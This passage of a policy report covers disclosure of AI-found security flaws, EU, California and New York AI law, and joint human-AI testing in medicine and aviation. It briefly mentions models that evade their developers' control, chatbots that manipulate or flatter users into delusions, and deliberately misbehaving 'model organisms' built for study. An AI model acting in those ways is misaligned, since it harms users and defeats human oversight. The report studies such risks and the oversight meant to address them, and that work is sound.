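The delay keeps the details from attackers while the maintainers work, and the deadline stops a company from ignoring the problem indefinitely.

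HAWK was an easy case because nobody had to install a fix. Anthropic warned the designers privately, then posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it published. A weakness in widely used cryptography is much harder to handle because no single maintainer can repair the mathematics. Banks, browser makers and governments each have to replace the method, and warning them may also show attackers where to look.

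Ordinary software flaws are easier to fix, but models find them in very large numbers. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos so they could find flaws in critical software. It also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 flaws marked fixed and 2,096 marked as reported to maintainers. By November, 217 were fixed and another 4,866 were reported but not fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In two months, the number of fixed flaws had grown by 15 and the number of reported flaws still without a fix by 2,770.

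Checking is a bottleneck even before the maintainers get involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the model had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of these, about one in six, and confirmed 94 per cent of those they examined. Some of the checking also falls on maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner.

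The ledger makes the results look worse than they are. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. The number of fixes may also have been out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 confirmed fixes by the end of November, almost three times the earlier figure but still only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws in open-source projects.

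Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time, and if Anthropic publishes before a fix is ready, attackers will get the details first. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how the company also widened access to its flaw-finding models in October. This will probably produce more reports for the same maintainers.

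### Review of dual-use research in biology

Coordinated disclosure begins after a discovery. Biologists developed a system that begins earlier, partly because of a dispute over bird flu. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out key details, then supported publication of revised papers in March 2012. By then, the altered viruses existed and Fouchier had described his work at a conference. That month, the US government told its agencies to review the projects they funded for similar risks.

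"Dual-use" research is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the fullest US policy for reviewing such research, which applies to federally funded work. The researcher first checks whether a project involves certain dangerous organisms or toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce a worrying result, such as a virus that spreads more easily or resists treatment. A committee at the researcher's institution reviews that judgement. If the project is in scope, the institution weighs the risks and benefits and writes a plan to reduce the risks, which the funding agency must approve. The plan can cover how the researchers will communicate their results. They must also keep checking as the work proceeds, because a project that seemed harmless can produce unexpected results.

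On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or better at spreading, until a new policy was ready. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2024 policy largely did not cover. The 2024 text explains how this kind of review works, but it is therefore not a reliable guide to an institution's current duties.

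### What review could add to a developer's framework

A frontier safety framework assesses what a model can do. Project review would also cover what a particular team intends to do with it and what will happen if they succeed. For a project like the HAWK one, the team could work out in advance which of the targets are in use, who will check the result, who will hear about it first, and when the work should stop. Anthropic did much of this anyway, for instance by consulting academics to confirm its findings. But in July it was still asking what to do about a weakness with immediate effects, while running a project that could easily find one.

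Review would also give the researchers someone to consult who doesn't share their interest in publishing. A written procedure would be better than a confidential request from a security agency, because the researchers would know the criteria beforehand and could challenge a decision.

A committee that meets once a month would be too slow. The HAWK work took 60 hours, so the committee would learn of such a result long after it existed. The plan would need a stopping rule that the researcher, or the software running the model, could apply immediately. Biology's lists of organisms and experiments would also be hard to copy. A list of widely used ciphers is easy to write, but a model that works in every field will sometimes find a hazard that nobody thought to list. Each extra reviewer would also increase the risk of a leak.

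The largest gap in oversight concerns amateurs working alone, who have no institution, funder or committee to review their work. The developer may be the only other party able to see it, and it sees a conversation without knowing who the person is or whether the result is real. The developer could train the model to recognise a possible discovery, explain coordinated disclosure and suggest whom to contact. A reporting channel for lone users would occasionally receive a real discovery, but it would also receive many false alarms like Allan Brooks's warning to the NSA, and the people who read such reports are already short of time.

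In cryptography, the recipient could easily rule out most false alarms by creating a new key and asking the sender to forge a signature for it. Brooks would have failed this test, and the HAWK attack on the smallest keys would have passed. The test would miss real weaknesses that still take too much computation to exploit, such as those in HAWK's larger keys. In biology, asking for a demonstration would be reckless because the sender would have to make the dangerous thing.

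## What do AI laws require for joint outputs?

AI developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to publish them. The EU has gone further, with rules on labelling, manipulation and human oversight. Neither treats joint outputs as a legal category, but the laws give companies and some of their customers duties that often depend on how much a person was involved.

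The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. These are the main duties for joint work:

| Duty | Who has it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: avoid harmful manipulation | Providers and professional users | Applies |
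| EU: support staff in learning about AI | Providers and professional users | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| EU: assess systemic risks | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August |
| EU: tell people they are talking to an AI | Providers | Applies since 2 August |
| EU: label deepfakes and some published text | Professional users | Applies since 2 August |
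| EU: put machine-readable marks on AI content | Providers | Applies to new systems since 2 August and older ones since 2 December |
| EU: human oversight and supply-chain duties for high-risk systems | Providers and professional users | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products |
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers | Applies since January |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

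### Purpose and misuse

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, including developers and many businesses that build products on other companies' models. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper or an employer. Someone who chats with a model for private reasons is neither, so a European in Allan Brooks's position would have no duties under the Act.

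A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, even if nobody means any harm. Suppose the instructions for a recruitment tool tell managers to read every application before accepting its ranking. A tired manager who approves fifty rankings without reading the applications is misusing the tool, and the provider should have expected this. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and consider how much knowledge and training professional users are likely to have.

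High-risk uses include hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. A system with one of these uses can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves the result of a finished human activity or prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that tidies the language of a teacher's finished comments could therefore be exempt, while one that proposes the grade probably would not be. Systems that profile individuals are never exempt.

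The exemption works when the person finishes before the model starts, but it is harder to apply to co-creation, where a draft may pass back and forth ten times. The Digital Omnibus simplified registration for exempt systems, but a provider must still document why it thinks its system qualifies.

### Can a person oversee the system?

Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Professional users will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

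Critics object that people can't provide the oversight such rules require. Ben Green reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after examining 41 policies. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the institutions that adopt them.

Some uplift research supports the first part of his argument, because the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got little benefit from checking the models' answers. The novices were trying to complete tasks, not supervise a system, but an overseer who can't recognise a wrong answer will have the same difficulty.

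The EU AI Act involves the user because, as its explanatory recitals note, risks come from how people use a system as well as from its design. Professional users know more than developers about the setting and the people affected. A caseworker can find out that a benefits applicant has just left hospital, for example, but the tool's developer can't. Oversight also gives someone the authority to stop a system that is going wrong. Article 14 places much of the burden on the provider, which must build a system that people can oversee.

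Giving both sides duties makes sense, but Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers should catch or require a trial to measure how many they do catch. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 suitable applicants and a trained reviewer reinstates ten of them. The employer could show that it had a competent reviewer with power to override the tool, but 40 people would still have been wrongly rejected. Medicine and aviation have more experience testing the person and the machine together.

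The Digital Omnibus also weakened the Act's training requirement. Providers and professional users once had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only "take measures to support" that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers thought the old duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small ones. Until the oversight rules apply, an employer using a hiring tool must meet this lighter duty, but the Act does not require it to appoint a competent overseer.

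### Duties along the supply chain

Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers cases where one company changes another's system. For example, a staffing agency might set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. Because this use gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.

The chatbot's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the agency. Under the amended article, this includes supplying technical documents, warning about known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the agency access for testing. This helps the agency, which knows the job and the applicants but knows less than the original provider about the model's weaknesses.

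However, the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the agency with duties it lacks the information to fulfil. Other rules would still help. Article 25 separately requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and providers of general-purpose models must already give documentation to companies that build on them.

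A newer rule divides responsibility between providers and professional users more precisely. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or sells one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A professional user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

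A company that makes an ordinary advertisement using an image generator with poor safeguards therefore does nothing wrong, though the generator's provider may have broken the law. If the company deliberately gets around good safeguards to make a banned image, it is at fault and the provider may not be. The provider must still correct misuse that it observes or others report. This approach judges each side by its own contribution, so one side's misconduct does not excuse the other's.

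### Labels for mixed work

Article 50 of the AI Act requires professional users to tell readers when an AI system generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Suppose a reporter asks a model for 600 words on a town's school budget. She corrects one figure and changes the headline, then her editor reads the article and approves it. The model wrote nearly all of it, but the newspaper doesn't have to label it, because someone reviewed the text and the newspaper is responsible for publishing it. The same would be true if they had found nothing to change. The newspaper would have to label the article if it published the model's draft without review or editorial control.

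The exception therefore depends on who checked the text and who answers for it, not on how much they edited it. That is reasonable if the aim is to give readers someone to hold responsible, and it avoids having to work out who wrote which words. But Article 50 sets no minimum standard for the review. An editor who glances at a fluent article might miss an invented quotation, and readers would have no label prompting them to be careful.

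The exception for human review covers only text, although Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) could give the impression that it also covers deepfakes. A newspaper that publishes a realistic AI-altered photograph of a mayor accepting a bribe must disclose the alteration, even if its editors approved the image. Work that is obviously artistic or satirical also needs a disclosure, but the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

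The second requirement applies to providers, which must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Editorial review does not exempt them, so the model's 600-word draft should carry a mark even though the newspaper can publish the article without a visible label. Retyping or rewriting the draft may remove the mark.

Providers don't have to mark the output when a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. This exemption is easy to apply when a model corrects commas, but harder when a small edit changes the meaning, as with the tenant whose complaint about her landlord became an accusation of theft. A provider could try to judge each edit or mark everything, but marking everything would make the mark less informative.

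Independent experts drew up a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for following these rules. The European Commission published the final version in June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference for showing compliance with Article 50 (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The Commission has also issued guidelines on Article 50, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. A publisher that relies on the exception would be wise to record who reviewed each piece and when, since it may have to show that the review took place.

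### Manipulation and Europe's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closest to regulating a joint outcome. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

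A regulator can prove a breach by showing that a chatbot distorted someone's behaviour, without showing that this was the aim. But the ban requires purposeful manipulation or deception, so it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that learned to flatter because users rewarded it. The regulator would also need evidence of what the person would have done without the chatbot, which a transcript rarely provides.

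Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a further duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they are meeting it. The code names these methods as examples:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and tests based on tasks
- red teaming and other adversarial tests
- human uplift studies
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it
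- simulations and proxy tests for classified material

The code therefore lists human uplift studies but doesn't require companies to run them. Under the code, tests should be at least state of the art and suit the model and the risk. They can examine a model's abilities, propensities or effects. A company could argue that expert red teaming is enough for a new model, as Anthropic now does for models that don't advance the frontier. Testers should also match realistic attackers' skill at getting results from the model, which would rule out a test using only naive questions.

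The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It singles out persuasion over several turns, especially when people can't detect it. However, it defines the risk as strategic influence over large populations or important decision-makers. It sets no minimum conversation length and does not require studies that follow users for weeks.

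A chatbot that leads many lonely people into delusions, each in separate conversations, fits this definition poorly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so widespread harm of this kind could still count. The code's rules on serious incidents are more likely to cover an individual case, because they include serious harm to mental health. But these rules apply only after the harm has occurred, and the company still has to learn of it and connect it to the model.

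### What California's definition leaves out

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but NIST's voluntary Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, includes "human-AI configuration" among 12 risks. This risk covers ways of working with AI that lead people to treat a system as human, rely on it too much, distrust it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it. One of the profile's suggested responses is to keep monitoring the outcomes of these arrangements. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile in January 2025, but that did not withdraw the profile.

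California's SB 53 is binding but much narrower in scope. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. These developers choose their own capability thresholds and describe how they test for them, so the law does not require uplift trials. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

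These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has several parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
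- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition distinguishes between a model helping a person and a model acting without one. A model's help to a person counts only for the listed weapons, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts largely alone or has escaped control. The table applies the definition to cases that would each be large enough to qualify.

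| Case | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A model gives a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon | Yes |
| A model plans and carries out a cyberattack after someone types a goal | Probably, if typing the goal is not meaningful oversight |
| A hacker and a model develop an attack together, and the hacker approves each step | No |
| A model helps someone build a conventional bomb | No |
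| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in separate conversations | No |

Most harmful joint work therefore fits none of the categories. The EU's rules treat human oversight as a safeguard, but under California's SB 53, a cyberattack can fall outside the definition because the attacker oversees it. Lawmakers may have thought that criminal law already covers a hacker who directs an attack, although SB 53 includes a model's help with releasing a biological weapon, which criminal law also covers.

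It will be hard to decide which oversight is meaningful. In Sperisen and colleagues' tests of hacking agents, the person only typed simple instructions and restarted stuck processes. A court could see that as supervision or as little more than keeping the computer running. If the court called it supervision, attacks that need almost no human skill could fall outside the definition.

"Materially contribute" is also vague. The developer doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one, but the law sets no minimum share. If a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 5 to 7 per cent, it is unclear whether that contribution is material. SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but it has no similar exclusion for a model working with a person.

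Another exclusion covers information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It would exclude a textbook protocol, but probably not help diagnosing why a particular batch of cells died, because that exact answer wouldn't be in a textbook. A developer can't exclude information merely because a competitor's model provides it. Some developers' own frameworks are less strict and allow comparisons with rival models.

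### New York's abandoned rule for human actors

New York's RAISE Act now defines catastrophic risk almost the same way California's law does, so it has the same gaps. But some of its duties are stricter: the final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to register with the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November.

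An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". When a person inflicted the harm, it counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and a different design, better security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

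Suppose a novice used a model to make and release a virus, and the model gave correct advice whenever the novice got stuck. The first condition would probably be met. The second would be the hardest to prove, because a developer could foresee that someone might try this even if it was not a probable result of releasing the model. The third would depend on whether a filter could have blocked the advice without making the model useless to biologists.

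That test would have excused developers in many cases, but it depended on what each side contributed and what the developer could have done about it. The earlier version also banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped both provisions when it rewrote the law to match California's more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

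Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' focus on transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write a particular uplift trial into law, but a weaker one for leaving supervised cyberattacks out of the definition of risk, since the laws could have defined risk more broadly without requiring any particular test.

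The final RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for a harm, but no longer includes a test for deciding when that is true. Victims have no right to sue under the Act, so they would have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

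## How do medicine and aviation test a person and a machine together?

Medicine has experience measuring how well human overseers catch a system's errors, which the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to do. Medical regulators ask manufacturers to assess clinicians and AI together, and researchers run trials that compare care with and without a machine's help. Aviation regulators have focused on how to divide work between a machine and a pilot or controller.

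### The human-AI team principle

In October 2021, the medical regulators of the US, Canada and the UK jointly published ten principles for devices that use machine learning. The seventh, in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), is to focus on "the performance of the human-AI team" when a model has a "human in the loop", meaning someone who takes part in the decision.

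The current text is *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, published in January 2025 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators try to align their approaches. The US regulator's page, FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now refers readers to it. The IMDRF text drops the condition about a human in the loop and calls for assessment in the setting where people will use the device. Manufacturers should consider how skilled the users are, whether they understand the output and its limits, and whether they might rely on it too much.

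Suppose a model marks 90 per cent of the tumours in a set of test images. That score is the same however a radiologist uses the model. A radiologist who dismisses half of its correct warnings benefits much less than the score suggests. Another may stop looking closely at unmarked areas and miss tumours she would have found alone.

These principles do not bind manufacturers. A newer draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), is neither regulation nor guidance, and only suggests that manufacturers consider studies that "explicitly assess the performance and safety of the human-AI team". It is more specific about the risks, which include clinicians tiring of checking the output, ignoring good advice, receiving too many alerts or gradually losing their own skills. Some of these problems develop over time, so a test before release may not detect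 them.

The draft also separates testing the model on new data from evaluating the whole device, including its users and their workflow. One option it lists is a "silent mode" study, in which the device processes real cases but clinicians don't see the results. This measures the model's accuracy in a real hospital but not the team's performance, because nobody acts on the output.

### How a reader study works

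In a reader study, the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without the AI. A typical one goes like this:

1. Researchers collect cases whose true answers they know, such as mammograms from women whose biopsies or later check-ups showed whether they had cancer.
2. Each clinician judges all the cases, half of them with the AI's output and half without it.
3. After a break of several weeks, long enough to forget most of the images, the clinicians judge the cases again with the two halves swapped.
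4. The researchers calculate sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the clinicians flag) and specificity (the share of people without it whom they clear).
5. They compare each clinician's results with and without the AI, and estimate whether the difference would hold for other clinicians and other cases.

Each clinician is compared with herself, so the result can't be due to one group happening to have stronger readers. This comparison is harder to make in an uplift trial that involves learning, because a novice who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it before trying again without the model.

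Researchers need both measures, because a clinician can raise her sensitivity just by flagging more people. Suppose a study includes 100 women with cancer and 100 without, and with the AI she finds 85 of the cancers instead of 75 but clears only 80 of the healthy women instead of 90. That is ten more cancers found and ten more false alarms. At a screening clinic where six in every 1,000 women have cancer, the same changes in her rates would mean fewer than one extra cancer found and about 99 extra false alarms per 1,000 women.

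In a reader study, the share of cases with disease is usually far higher than in a normal day's work, and no patient's health depends on the answers. Clinicians may therefore behave differently than they would in a clinic.

Testing the model alone as well gives the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues want for uplift trials. A person working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites two studies that found this. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone in both cases. In the other, doctors using language models were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without them, and the models alone did better than both groups.

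### A trial of 106,000 women

A Swedish mammography trial that tested a whole screening process on real patients produced a more encouraging result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The AI-supported method cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

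| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

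The researchers had decided in advance that AI should not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the confidence interval narrowly excludes a larger increase. Their approach resembles the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for dangerous abilities.

The gain in sensitivity was significant, but it probably overstates how many cancers the standard process would have missed until they caused symptoms. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the two groups had similar numbers of cancers to begin with, most of the extra ones would not have appeared as interval cancers within two years.

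Screening is meant to find cancers before they cause symptoms, and Lund University reports that most of the cancers found were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some may have been growing too slowly ever to harm the woman, and finding those also raises sensitivity. Longer follow-up would help show how many of the extra diagnoses were useful.

The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. Neither gap matters much to a health service choosing between the two processes.

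Such evidence takes years to gather. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000, so even this large trial recorded only 175. The results were published in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined.

### When the public asks a chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested members of the public paired with general-purpose chatbots. Their Oxford-led trial randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

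Participants worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, then listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed relevant conditions.

| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
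|---|---|---|
| Name at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose what to do about as well as people with one, and were significantly better at naming a condition. Their odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies an uplift ratio, U, of about 0.7 for that task. The synergy ratio, S, was at most 34.5 ÷ 94.9 = 0.36.

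The transcripts help to explain this. Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with users they did so only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

Even when the models suggested the correct condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency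 care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models' score of 94.9 per cent when tested alone is closer to a ceiling for the conversation than to a realistic alternative, because they received a complete account written by doctors, which no patient could provide. The mammography software had an easier task because it analysed the scan itself rather than someone's description of it. Its users also knew what a tumour looks like. These differences probably explain much of the contrast between the two trials, though the chest X-ray study shows that expert users and direct access to the image are not always enough.

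Tests without real users did not predict the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants. Simulated users made the models look better here but made a model look worse in the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction.

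The trial took place between August and October 2024, and the models it tested are now well out of date. Newer models may ask better questions and suggest fewer wrong conditions, but only another trial can show how much this helps their users. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient can check a symptom when the chatbot asks about it, but may also be frightened or in pain, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict those percentages, which is a good reason to test current chatbots on people.

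### Aviation's levels of teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by what they leave for a person to do. The table combines its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, with a summary that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

| Level | Example | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
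| 0: information automation | Analysing data in the background | The system has no direct user and no link to decisions |
| 1: assistance | Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot | The system helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2A: cooperation | Detecting and resolving conflicts in air traffic | The system does tasks assigned in advance to help a person reach their own goal |
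| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one pilot | Both work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go |
| 3A: more autonomous | One person on the ground managing several drones | The system works independently, but the person can override it |
| 3B: fully autonomous | A flight with no human operator | The system does everything |

The requirements for shared awareness change most between Levels 2A and 2B. At Level 2A, the system must report what it has decided or done, but it and the person don't need a common picture of the situation until Level 2B. At that level, EASA wants the system to keep its own up-to-date representation of the aircraft, the surroundings and the person's state, and to use it to improve the person's awareness. The system should also be able to diagnose an abnormal situation and assess a solution that the pilot proposes.

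To keep handovers clear, EASA distinguishes all the tasks a system may ever perform from those it has at a given moment. The full set is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At Level 2A, the designers also decide in advance who does each task and when, while at Level 2B this division can change during the flight. The pilot and the system may exchange a task, but they may never both hold it at once. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages speed while the pilot controls attitude and trim without touching the throttles.

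The system should also warn people before it does something that affects the rest of their work. For example, the crew need to know before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft flies. It must also alert them early enough to respond when conditions become unsafe for it to operate, and their training should cover that response.

Explanations can add to a pilot's workload, so EASA wants designers to match the length and timing of explanations to the person's expertise, their trust in the system and the urgency of the situation. An experienced pilot in an emergency may need a few words or nothing until afterwards, while a novice on a quiet flight can use more detail. People should be able to ask for more.

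These are objectives for designers, and EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of them. Unlike the medical trials, they provide no evidence that a particular team performs well, but they identify what a trial should examine, such as whether a pilot notices when a task passes between pilot and machine. In its September summary, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the person can realistically perform the expected role in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

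The rules are still in progress. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation. EASA's September summary lists only the first proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

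### What transfers to general-purpose models

Medicine and aviation have advantages that most co-creation lacks. A manufacturer declares what its device is for, trained professionals use it, and a biopsy or a flight record can often show who was right. A general-purpose model might help the same person with a headache and then with a letter to a landlord, and there is no comparable test of whether the letter was good.

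Still, much of what people do with these models includes narrower tasks whose answers researchers can check. In a reader study of code, for example, researchers could plant known flaws in some programs, ask the same programmers to review them with and without a model, and count the flaws found and the false alarms. The chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues shows that researchers can also run such a test with untrained users, by choosing one common use and asking experts to agree on the answers beforehand.

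Testing a person and a machine together needn't be very expensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under two months and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. Staff time would cost much more, but a large developer could afford to repeat such a trial for every major model.

Repeating trials matters because each one tests one version of a model with one group of users. A five-year trial suits a screening program better than a chatbot that changes every few months. Medicine is starting to face this problem too, as some manufacturers build devices on other companies' general-purpose models. IMDRF warns that a device may get worse when the underlying model changes, and suggests checking how often the supplier updates the model and what support the supplier promises.

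Aviation's rule that only one side holds a task at a time would suit AI agents, which carry out actions for a user. A coding agent could run the tests while a person alone decides when to release the program. It could also tell the user before sending an email or deleting a file, much as a crew is warned about the undercarriage. The rule is much less useful for writing, where a person and a model may both revise the same sentence. When the model changed the tenant's "hasn't returned" to "stole", neither of them was clearly responsible for checking what the new word meant.

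EASA also suggests matching the testing of a tool to how far people rely on it. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Independent verification is difficult for general-purpose models. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study mostly couldn't recognise a right answer, so their checks would hardly count as verification. A second model may not help much either if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

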